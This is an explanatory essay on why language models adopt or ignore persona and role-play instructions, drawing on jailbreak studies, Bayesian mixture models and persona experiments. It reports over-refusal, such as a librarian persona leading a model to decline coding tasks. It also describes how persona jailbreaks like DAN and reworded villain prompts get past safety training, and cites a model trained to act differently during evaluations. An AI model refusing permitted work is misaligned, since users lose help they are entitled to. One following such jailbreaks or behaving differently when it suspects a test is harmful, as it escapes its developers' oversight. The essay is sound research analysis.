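# Why some language models ignore persona and role-play instructions

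## Persona instructions, instruction tuning and safety training

A persona instruction is text in a prompt that tells a language model to be or answer as a particular character, profession or kind of person. Businesses use these instructions to give a chatbot a name and a manner. People playing text games use them to create characters to talk to, such as a detective or a dragon, and some users hope the character will say things the model normally would not. Given the same instruction, one model will change its voice, its opinions and its account of who it is, while another will answer much as before. This may sometimes mean that the second model is robust.

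When a model ignores a persona instruction, the instruction makes no difference to its answer, but whether people see this as a failure depends on the persona. For example, one prompt might tell the model to talk like a pirate and ask why most coasts have two high tides a day, while another tells it to answer as "a bad person" and asks about a foreign country. A model that ignores these instructions explains the tides in its ordinary prose and describes the country as civilly as it would for anybody. Most people would count the first answer as a small failure, even if the explanation is excellent, and the second as a success. A model can also ignore an instruction openly, by announcing that it will not play the part and then either answering anyway or stopping there.

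### From text prediction to a default assistant

A language model starts out as a text predictor. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the distribution as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens so far. The formula has no term for a speaker, but the training text is full of speakers, in novels, screenplays, interviews and forum arguments. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue that story plausibly, a predictor has to track what each of them knows and wants.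 A predictor that can do this across every kind of document can, in effect, voice a great many characters.

The text so far determines which character a pretrained language model voices. An early way to turn such a model into a chatbot was to write the opening of a script, hidden from the user, with a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever someone fitting the description would say next. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 version whose script consisted of fourteen sample conversations.

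On this account the assistant is already a persona, and a persona instruction just adds to the script. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the hidden description is brief, so the conversation that follows extends it and can overwrite it. They also argue that the model doesn't settle on one character at the start, and they compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object. If the chatbot regenerates the reply that reveals the object, it sometimes names a different one that fits all the earlier answers equally well. In the same way, the text so far rules out some characters and leaves others available. It would therefore be rather odd for a model trained only to predict text to ignore a clear persona instruction.

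Instruction tuning trains a text-predicting model on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it does what the prompt asks. Afterwards the model can produce a helpful assistant without a script, and this assistant is its default character when nobody assigns another. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the processes that may shape that character: curated sample conversations, reinforcement learning (training by reward) from human feedback, and training against a written statement of how the model should behave. Marks and colleagues think all this training selects and refines one of the characters the model could already produce, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Lu and colleagues took measurements inside three open models and concluded that training ties a model only loosely to its default character.

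Instruction tuning seems to have two opposing effects on how readily a model adopts a persona. It gives the model a default character, which should make other characters harder to bring out. But it also rewards the model for following instructions in the prompt, including persona instructions such as "talk like a pirate". Knowing that a model was instruction-tuned is not enough to tell which effect is stronger.

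Safety training teaches a model to decline or redirect harmful requests. Developers often mix it in with instruction tuning, so the two can be hard to tell apart in a finished model. Its most visible effect is that the model refuses all or part of some requests, and its most visible side effect is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to write the wolf's lines for a school play because the wolf makes threats. Shanahan and colleagues remark that safety guardrails can also dampen a model's creativity. They do not measure this effect, but if they are right, safety training could make a model play even harmless characters less imaginatively.

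### Where the instruction sits

Either a developer or a user can give a model a persona instruction. A developer can put it in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, usually takes priority over the user's instructions, and is often hidden from the user. A user can type it as a message.

The difference matters because developers train models to treat the two sources unequally, according to a ranking that researchers call an instruction hierarchy. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, puts fixed "root" rules first, then system messages, developer messages, user messages, and finally guidelines that context alone can override (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and calls the application builder's instructions "developer" messages, but most researchers would call either one a system prompt.

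Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar example, in which a user's request to be roasted should generally override the default against abuse. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rule against helping to make a bomb, so no character they assign can override it either. Under rules like these, a model is sometimes right to ignore a persona instruction. For example, if a developer has told the model to remain a bank's customer-service agent and the user asks for a pirate, the model should remain the agent. A test that places its persona in the system prompt is therefore not quite equivalent to one that places the same words in a user message.

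OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a text reorganised around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noted that the new text uses "GPT" instead of "the assistant" for the model. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

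OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave, but the models do not always follow it. In OpenAI's own evaluations, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from tone to safety and include no separate rate for personas.

### Uptake, harmful compliance and refusal

Discussions of persona prompts tend to conflate several things that can vary separately. Persona uptake is how far a model's answers adopt the assigned character's voice, claimed identity, opinions or actions. Harmful compliance is giving harmful help, in or out of character.

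A model can adopt a persona and still refuse harmful requests. For example, a model told to play a pirate can use pirate dialect to refuse a request for bomb instructions. The reverse is also possible in principle. A model told to play a criminal could drop the character immediately and give dangerous instructions in its usual voice. A test that counts only unsafe answers would score the first model as immune to the persona and the second as susceptible, even though only the first model took on its character.

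Refusals also need careful interpretation, because a model may decline to play the character but still answer the question, or play the character but decline to answer. A safe answer can also comply with the request, as when a model asked to play "a bad person" complains about a country's weather, which harms nobody.

Models can take on a role partially. Lu and colleagues wrote system prompts for 275 roles, asked models 240 questions under each role, and had another language model sort the answers into three grades. In the top grade, the model fully assumes the role and never mentions being an AI. In the middle grade, it shows some of the role's attributes but still identifies itself as an AI. Models given roles close to the default assistant, such as lawyer, typically did this, offering legal advice while calling themselves language models. The bottom grade is less useful here because it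 combines models that refuse the role with models that merely fail to take it on.

### The early history

The best-known persona prompt appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old student posted it on Reddit in December 2022. The prompt was an instruction to play "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of the usual rules. In that role, ChatGPT offered opinions it normally declined to give. Within days, some users found that ChatGPT had begun refusing certain questions even as DAN, including some about covid-19. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again, and numbered versions followed into 2023.

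OpenAI declined to comment on DAN. Its chief technology officer at the time, Mira Murati, had told the newspaper that ChatGPT's model was getting weekly updates, and users suspected that some of these closed the loopholes they had found. If so, the public could not tell whether the updated model behaved more consistently under personas in general or had only learned to recognize one widely copied prompt.

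In February 2023, OpenAI released guidelines on how ChatGPT should handle sensitive topics (Kopytoff, 2023). For example, ChatGPT should decline requests for pornography, and on subjects like racism it should describe the views people hold without judging groups. The Model Spec came later, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an edition meant to cover every reason its models should refuse.

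The first large measurement came in the spring of 2023. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo through the system parameter, OpenAI's name at the time for the slot that holds the system prompt. Sixty-nine were historical figures, including dictators and athletes; twelve were common names from six countries; and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person". Under each persona, the model commented on more than a hundred subjects, including countries, religions and professions, mostly in reply to requests for something negative. It also completed phrases from an existing test set. The two tasks produced just over half a million outputs in total.

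An automated scorer rated toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score from five tries for each pairing of persona and subject. They also measured what they call the probability of responding, which is how often the model answered requests that invited toxicity.

| Persona | Toxicity | Probability of responding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 0.17 |
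| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The headline figure was a rise in toxicity of up to six times, about the difference between "a bad person" and no persona. The response rates in the right-hand column seem at least as interesting. "A normal person" gives the model hardly any character to take on, and toxicity barely changed, yet the model answered nearly three times as often as it did with no persona. Businesspeople show the same pattern more strongly. A persona may both supply content, nasty or otherwise, and move the model away from the default assistant, which tends to refuse. The study was not designed to test that. It also didn't measure whether the model took on the persona, so an insult from "a bad person" counts as toxicity whether or not it is good role-play.

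Deshpande and colleagues took their results as a sign that the safety training of the time was brittle and relied on patches. The model they tested is long out of date, but the effect persists in newer models. For *Persona Non Grata* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues wrote personality descriptions of about fifty words, high or low on traits such as agreeableness, and put them in the system prompts of four open models. Only a few of the descriptions were of manipulative or callous types. The researchers then gave the models roughly 380 prompts, mostly from safety benchmarks. Across the personalities, a classifier marked an average of 17.3% of answers unsafe for Llama-3.1-8B and 31.6% for Gemma-3-27B, with two Qwen models in between. Llama's rate without a persona was 3.3%.

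When the numbers rise like this, the persona clearly had an effect. A flat result is harder to interpret. The model may have learned conduct that persists when its character changes, or it may just be bad at playing characters. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that characters based only on style prompts tend to break down over long dialogues and changes of scene. A model that can't hold a persona would look just as safe when told to play a villain, so a flat result alone doesn't show the tester which explanation is correct.

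## Possible reasons for ignoring a persona, and what each predicts

At least six explanations could account for a model answering in its usual way when prompted to play a villain. These explanations can overlap, and a model may ignore different personas for different reasons.

### Six explanations

A model may ignore a persona simply because it reads poorly, either failing to work out what the persona would say or losing track of the description before it reaches the question. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) points out, in a setting unrelated to safety, that a tester can easily mistake this for control, meaning the ability to apply a persona only where it is relevant. The researchers gave models a persona with a high or low taste for risk and asked which of two phone cases, differing only in colour, they would use. Taste for risk shouldn't affect that choice, so a steady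 answer looks like good control, but a model that ignored the persona altogether would also give a steady answer. They therefore added a question about which of two sales regions to take on, where taste for risk should matter. A steady choice of phone case is evidence of control only if the choice of region changes with the persona.

Weak models can also look safe because they can't follow the request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested about thirty ways of getting harmful help from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The study used 32 requests based on the developers' own safety testing, and the answers were labelled by hand. When the requests were encoded, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful help 3% of the time, but 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor relevant answers. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful help 34% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo had no such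 trouble with role-play. One role-play prompt got harmful help from it on 97% of requests, and from GPT-4 on 75%.

A model may ignore a persona because its defaults are too strong. It understands the persona well enough, but its habits as the default assistant outweigh any persona, whether kind or cruel. A tester can distinguish this from poor understanding by asking the model to describe, in the third person, how the character would answer. For example, a model with strong defaults will accurately describe how a pirate would explain the tides, but when told to be the pirate, it will explain them in its usual style.

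A model may also ignore a persona because it gives low priority to the source of the instruction. In an apparent example from Wei and colleagues, a villain text drew no harmful help from GPT-4 as a user message, but drew it on 53% of requests as the system prompt. However, the text's position may not explain the whole difference, because the villain text also replaced a system prompt telling GPT-4 that it was a helpful assistant.

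Another possibility is that the model recognises a type of malicious role-play prompt and refuses it. Claude v1.3 seems to have done this. Wei and colleagues tested it with four role-play texts from a public website. Three drew no harmful help, and the fourth drew harmful help on 9% of requests (the paper's discussion gives zero for all four). Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. The refusals were broad enough that, under the same texts, the model also declined a harmless question about a mythical creature. Yet several techniques that involved no character worked on it, and at least one technique succeeded for each of the 32 requests. Anthropic learned that training data can matter a great deal here when it accidentally left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training.

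A model may also play the role but keep the default assistant's values. A pirate persona would then swear freely but still refuse to help build a bomb. Marks and colleagues discuss a related idea, in which one character plays another as an actor would, either faithfully or with some of the actor's own aims showing through. On that view, a villain with scruples is the default assistant playing the part slightly unfaithfully. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that the default assistant's values do not always persist. The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B fifteen paragraph-length personas and estimated how strongly each one favoured each of 500 tasks. Some personas' preferences differed measurably from the default assistant's. The researchers chose six personas for further study partly because of these differences, so the six can't show how common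 such shifts are. A change in task preferences also doesn't establish a willingness to do harm.

Finally, a model may ignore a persona because the prompt resembles an evaluation. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of label to its code only during evaluations. Afterwards, the model added the labels when the prompt mentioned or implied an evaluation. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to do this, the experiment doesn't show whether any commercial model ignores villain personas for the same reason.

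### What each explanation predicts

Three changes to a test would separate most of these explanations. The first adds a harmless persona that matches the harmful one in length, detail and position, such as an easygoing landlord in place of a callous one. The second rewords the harmful persona, keeping the character but dropping the phrases that villain prompts usually contain. The third moves the persona, word for word, from the user's message to the system prompt.

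| Explanation | Matched harmless persona | Reworded harmful persona | Move to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the persona poorly | Little uptake | Little uptake, unless the new wording is easier to follow | Little change |
| Default habits outweigh every persona | Little uptake | Little uptake | Little change, unless the habits are weaker there |
| Ranks the source low | Little uptake from a user's message | Little uptake from a user's message | Uptake rises for both personas |
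| Recognises a malicious type | Full uptake, unless the refusals are over-broad | Harmful compliance rises if the wording hides the type | Little change, unless training covered only one position |
| Plays the role, keeps its values | Full uptake | Voice changes, harmful compliance stays low | Voice may strengthen, harmful compliance stays low |
| Suspects a test | Full uptake, unless this prompt also looks like a test | Harmful compliance rises if the prompt now looks like ordinary use | Changes only if the prompt looks more or less like a test |

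The rewording column matters most for judging whether a model is robust. If harmful compliance stays low while the voice changes, the resistance probably doesn't depend on particular phrases. If compliance rises, the cause is unclear, because new wording can both hide a malicious type and make the prompt look less like a test. To separate these effects, the tester could keep the villain's wording and change its surroundings, for example by placing it deep in a routine exchange about invoices.

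Moving the persona to the system prompt isn't possible for every model. Claude v1.3 had no equivalent to the GPT models' system prompt. Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role, so in the study of task preferences the persona and the task were in the same user message.

### A model as a mixture of characters

A simple probabilistic account explains why some of these kinds of resistance should last longer than others. It builds on Shanahan and colleagues' view that a model keeps a distribution over many characters, which the dialogue narrows. In their view, none of these characters is the authentic one, so a user who coaxes abuse out of a chatbot has not uncovered its real nature. The model can produce abusive characters because its training text contains abusive people.

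That argument covers base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction. Marks and colleagues extend it to finished assistants in their persona selection model. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer, and they expect training on it to make the assistant more like that character. This would explain why a model trained to insert security flaws into code without being asked may later express a wish to harm people. A person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. The broader change does not appear if the training prompts ask for insecure code, since complying is then no evidence of bad character. The researchers compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

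The strictest form of this view is that all further training is conditioning. The model remains a pure predictor, and each example only raises or lowers the probability of various characters. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to give it a harmless probability problem or ask it to plan a mass poisoning. The model had to continue the user's message, not reply to it. It gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across fifty variants it systematically favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, whereas the base model typically put both sides near 50%. One explanation they offer is that the assistant's traits leak into every character the model produces. This is one way a model could play a role and keep its values.

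### How much text it takes to switch

With just two candidates, the persona and the default assistant, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after a prompt of $n$ sentences, $s_1$ to $s_n$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona}\mid s_1\ldots s_n)}{P(\text{assistant}\mid s_1\ldots s_n)}=\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{assistant})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(s_i\mid \text{persona},\,s_1\ldots s_{i-1})}{P(s_i\mid \text{assistant},\,s_1\ldots s_{i-1})}$$

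The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which express how likely the persona was before the prompt. Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a sentence fits the persona than the assistant. The persona becomes more likely than the assistant once the total passes zero.

As an invented example, suppose the prior odds of the persona against the assistant are 1 to 1,000 and every sentence triples them. After six sentences the odds are 729 to 1,000, so the assistant is still more likely. After seven they are 2,187 to 1,000, and the persona is more likely. If further training cuts the prior odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the persona becomes more likely after thirteen sentences.

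| Sentences in the prompt | Persona's probability, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Persona's probability, prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.003% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 95% | 2% |
| 13 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 93% |

If one model's prior odds of playing a villain are a thousand times lower than another's, it needs six more sentences of prompting before it adopts the role. A tester who used three-sentence villain prompts would call both models immune. One who used nine-sentence prompts would see only one model play the villain and think they were entirely different kinds of model.

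Training can also change how much a sentence counts. Suppose a villain prompt has ten sentences that would each normally triple the odds of the villain persona over the assistant, but the model has learned to give no weight to the six that resemble known villain prompts. The other four raise the odds from 1:1,000 to 81:1,000, so the assistant stays well ahead. An attacker could repeat the six recognised sentences a hundred times without effect, because the training removes all weight from the sentences it covers. But if the attacker rewords three of them so that the model no longer recognises them, seven sentences count and the persona leads.

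Most of the six explanations fit the formula. Poor reading makes every likelihood ratio close to one, and strong defaults are a low prior for all personas. A model that ranks users low gives a sentence less weight in a user's message than in the system prompt. One that recognises a malicious type gives certain sentences no weight, or counts them against the persona. A model that keeps its values still adopts the persona, but changes what the persona does. Suspicion of a test fits less neatly because it adds a third candidate, an assistant being tested.

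A developer could also lower the model's prior for villains alone. The model would then play the pirate but resist the reworded villain as firmly as the original. A model that was keeping its values would do the same, and it would take a longer prompt to reveal the difference.

### Whether real models behave this way

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of this formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answers yes-or-no questions in character, for example as a narcissist, and measured the probability of an in-character answer to a new question. As in the invented example, that probability stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for held-out data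 correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97 across different strengths of activation steering.

The fitted log-odds followed $b + gN^{k}$, where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ the prior log-odds, $g$ a constant and $k$ a power below one, so evidence added up more slowly than in a plain sum. A low prior therefore delays the switch for longer, although enough examples would still produce it. If $k$ were one half, and the first sentence still tripled the odds, the persona in the invented example would need 40 sentences to overcome odds of 1 to 1,000, and 159 to overcome 1 to 1,000,000.

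These were small open models, and the prompts contained worked examples of the character, whereas a persona instruction usually contains a description. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers. These results are therefore a poor basis for estimating an exact sentence count for a current commercial model.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested which part of the formula instruction tuning changes. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, using harmful requests and three personality tests. Tuning lowered the estimated prior for unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour returned with enough examples, as it does for the lower-prior model in the invented example. In their experiments on small models trained from scratch, however, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected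 outputs also changed the probabilities the models gave to individual examples, so training can also change the evidence terms.

The good fit doesn't prove that models follow Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues also fitted three curves not based on Bayesian theory to seven instruction-tuned models of up to 405 billion parameters. All four curves had similar average errors, between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues claim only that the Bayesian reading is compatible with what models do.

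### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture picture into a theorem. They score the behaviour in a sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the unprompted model as

$$P=\alpha P_{-}+(1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

where $P_{-}$ is an ill-behaved component with weight $\alpha$ and $P_{+}$ is a well-behaved one. The theorem assumes that:

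- $\alpha$ is greater than zero;
- whatever the prompt, the expected score of sentences from $P_{-}$ is at most $\gamma$, a negative number;
- in text drawn from $P_{-}$, each further sentence favours $P_{-}$ over $P_{+}$ by more than some fixed $\beta>0$ on average, measured as a log likelihood ratio, however much text came before.

Then for any margin $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt that brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length of

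$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences. The weight $\alpha$ appears only inside a logarithm, which is why making bad behaviour rarer delays the switch and never prevents it. If each sentence triples the odds and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives 10 sentences for an $\alpha$ of one in a thousand and 16 for one in a million. These are a little higher than the 7 and 13 of the earlier example because the theorem asks for more than a narrow lead.

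It is easy to accept that $\alpha$ is positive, since we can write any model's distribution as a mixture by grouping the sources of its training text. That the component behaves badly under every prompt is a stronger assumption. It must hold even when the prompt is the opening of a thank-you letter, and I doubt that many villains in real training text are so consistent. The assumption also excludes any model whose training has made even its worst characters refuse after certain prompts.

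The fixed $\beta$ fits poorly with the finding by Bigelow and colleagues that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. This doesn't defeat the argument, because Wolf and colleagues also prove a version in which $\beta$ shrinks slowly enough as the prompt grows that the total evidence still rises without limit. If the total had a limit, no prompt could overcome a low enough prior.

Nobody knows how to extract $P_{-}$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. They fed text from this copy to the original model, which began to give disagreeable answers after about three sentences, close to what their estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ implied. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they tried, they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30 and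 $\beta$ at between 5 and 20. The largest $\alpha$ in that range is only about one in 66 million, but even the smallest $\beta$, 5, multiplies the odds by about 150 with every sentence, so the invented tripling may be far too low.

They also found that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in the model before safety training. They conjecture from this that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

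The experiment supports the theorem's mechanism for one family of models and for two fairly mild behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. The results apply less clearly to ordinary persona instructions, because the theorem guarantees only that some effective prompt exists, and the experiment's prompts came from a model trained to misbehave. A two-line villain description may provide much weaker evidence than those prompts. A model could also resist by some means other than a low $\alpha$ without contradicting the theorem, provided that this breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

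### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two hypotheses about why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that a model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. A detailed villain persona does this almost by definition, since it is an instruction and a faithful continuation of it is harmful. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a narrower range of text than pretraining does, so the model can follow an unusual request that it hasn't been trained to refuse.

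They tested the first idea by altering prompts that exploited the competition. When they replaced the crucial instruction in one technique with a harmless one, GPT-4's harmful answers fell from 22% to 6%, and when they reversed the instructions in another, the rate fell from 25% to zero. Their main evidence for the second idea is the encoded requests that GPT-4 could read and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. They concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem and might make the mismatch worse. But they had no access to the training of the commercial models they tested, and they call their confirmation indirect.

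The two hypotheses suggest different failures for personas. If the objectives compete, a more detailed and insistent villain prompt should succeed more often, even when the model recognises it. An unfamiliar villain prompt should succeed where a familiar one fails if the generalisation is mismatched. Claude v1.3 fits the second pattern better, since it refused nearly all the role-play prompts but remained vulnerable to other techniques.

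Later researchers have mostly adopted these ideas and less often tested them. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) uses the two hypotheses to sort attacks. It reports that open models deliberately strengthened against attacks can match the safest models, although most models still struggle with sustained pressure over several turns. These results measure how models fare against each group of attacks, but they don't show that the hypothesized cause is the real one.

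*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) aims to test mismatched generalisation directly. The researchers hypothesise that techniques a model withstands one at a time may succeed in combination, because the combination is further from anything in safety training, and they regard their results as confirming this. But the mixture model also predicts this result, because two pieces of evidence that are each too weak to bring out a character can be strong enough together. The success of combined techniques therefore can't show which account is correct.

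Automated searches can find meaningless strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, a case that fits neither the mixture model nor a contest between objectives very well. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string makes a more compliant assistant seem more likely. They suspect that it corrupts the model's portrayal of the character, so some failures of safety training may involve no change of persona.

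Wei and colleagues also suggested that resolving the competition might require including human values in pretraining, so that safety training doesn't have to work against a finished predictor. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried a version of this, training a desired persona into a model from the first token. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a multiple-choice test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of the advantage appeared only after further training tied the values to the assistant. This fits the finding of *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) that personas take shape early in pretraining and that later training mainly strengthens or weakens them. Early training may give the assistant better values to draw on, but the assistant still has to be trained to use them.

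## Comparing models on harmless personas

Tests with harmless personas can show whether a model takes on characters at all, which helps in interpreting its resistance to villain personas. Researchers have run many such tests, usually for other reasons, such as to see whether personas improve code or introduce bias. The results differ widely between models, and a model that appears unaffected by personas on one measure can appear strongly affected on another.

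### A librarian asked to write code

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. They wrote three system prompts that each described a person over several paragraphs, with a personal history, working preferences and a few inner tensions. Maya is a senior engineer who likes structure, Ron is a start-up engineer who likes to keep things minimal, and Linnea is a research librarian. A fourth, neutral prompt had no persona.

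Each model attempted 12 programming tasks five times under each prompt, for a total of 480 replies. Each task involved tidying code, fixing a bug or writing a new program, and all required a complete block of code. Automated tests scored each reply from 0 to 1 by the share of test cases it passed.

| Persona | Opus 4.8, score | Opus 4.8, change in length | GPT-5.5, score | GPT-5.5, change in length |
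|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | | 0.97 | |
| Maya (thorough engineer) | 0.87 | +16% | 0.96 | −3% |
| Ron (minimalist engineer) | 0.90 | −30% | 0.96 | −25% |
| Linnea (librarian) | 0.67 | −20% | 0.95 | −9% |

Linnea's biography doesn't mention code, hedging or turning down work, but 55 of Opus's 60 replies as Linnea included an in-character disclaimer, typically that she was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve replies contained no code. One began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." GPT-5.5 received the same biography, never added a disclaimer and wrote the code every time, except for one reply that hit the length limit and came back empty.

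The replies without code account for most of the drop in Opus's score, because they score zero. If those 12 replies had matched Opus's usual average, its overall score as Linnea would have been about 0.86. All 12 came from three of the four tasks that asked for a new program. When the prompt supplied code to tidy or fix, Opus always wrote some code, usually after mentioning that it was a librarian. Perhaps a librarian is more likely to try to fix existing code than to write a program from scratch, but with 12 tasks this is only a guess.

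GPT-5.5 did not ignore every persona, since its replies as Ron were 25% shorter. Ron's biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', and GPT-5.5 may have just followed that sentence. Maya's biography has no such sentence, and the length of GPT-5.5's replies as Maya hardly changed, while Opus wrote 16% more. GPT-5.5 seems to act on what a persona explicitly states and infer little beyond that, whereas Opus also seems to infer what such a person would do. Testing this would require removing the sentence about short code from Ron's biography, which Salomon and colleagues did not do.

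### Planned tests and later counts

Salomon and colleagues pre-registered their study, fixing their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. This makes it harder to present a pattern noticed afterwards as a prediction. In their main planned test, they examined whether the effect of a persona depends on the model. They found that it did for output length in tokens (p = 0.008, or p = 0.00003 after they removed six GPT-5.5 replies that had hit the length limit).

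The study included Linnea as a control, to check that a long biography with no engineering in it would leave the models near their baseline. The planned analysis rejected this prediction for Opus and was inconclusive for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's average score barely moved, but the study can't rule out a modest effect.

The researchers didn't expect the disclaimers or the replies without code, and they defined and counted them only after reading the replies. A gap of 55 to 0 is too large to be due to chance. The list of phrases that counted as a disclaimer is partly based on Opus's wording (it includes "wrong Linnea"), so it might miss other kinds of disclaimer in GPT-5.5's replies. The count of replies without code doesn't have that problem.

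Salomon and colleagues' planned analysis assumed that a persona has the same effect on every task, but Opus's refusals were concentrated in three of them. When they allowed for this, the models' difference in correctness was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The difference in visible length remained strong, but they had made length their main measure after the fact because the two companies count tokens differently. The study is therefore good evidence that the two models respond differently to personas, and weaker evidence that a librarian persona would lower Opus's scores on new tasks.

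### Rival explanations for the difference

Salomon and colleagues suggest that a persona works like a soft instruction that competes with the model's default habit of helping by writing code. In their interpretation, Opus often follows the persona, while GPT-5.5 follows the habit. They list three other explanations that predict the same behaviour: Opus may have had more training in role-play, may give persona text a higher priority as an instruction, or may start from a more human-like picture of the characters it is given. They did not measure the internals of either model.

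In Ron's results, GPT-5.5 shortened its replies in response to a biography in the system prompt, so it can evidently read such a biography and does not disregard everything placed there. This makes two of the six explanations for ignoring a persona less likely in this case: that the model reads the persona poorly, or that it gives the source low priority. A strong default habit of writing code remains a plausible explanation, since a model with that habit can still write shorter code.

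The models may also have interpreted the prompt differently. Nothing in Linnea's biography says that she can't program. GPT-5.5 may have treated it as a description of who is helping, and Opus as a description of what help is available. A library that wants a chatbot to stick to library business would prefer Opus's reading. A developer who pasted in a biography to set a friendly tone would want a program rather than three books.

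### Personas that make a model less capable

Models playing personas were claiming to lack abilities well before Linnea. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. When told to be a physically disabled person, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 often declined to do mathematics, citing its disability, although it rejected that stereotype when asked about it directly. Its accuracy in this role was on average 33% lower, in relative terms, than in the role of an able-bodied person, and abstentions made up 58% of its errors.

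The persona instructions were partly responsible for this. One was to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", and another required "strict accordance" with the identity. ChatGPT-3.5 was following the instruction, but its interpretation was prejudiced. In this experiment, a model that ignored the persona would have given better and fairer answers.

Telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse, or not to make stereotypical assumptions, had little effect. Making the persona a physically disabled historian helped considerably on history questions. A stated profession seems to count as evidence that the character knows the subject, and Linnea's biography gave Opus no such evidence about programming.

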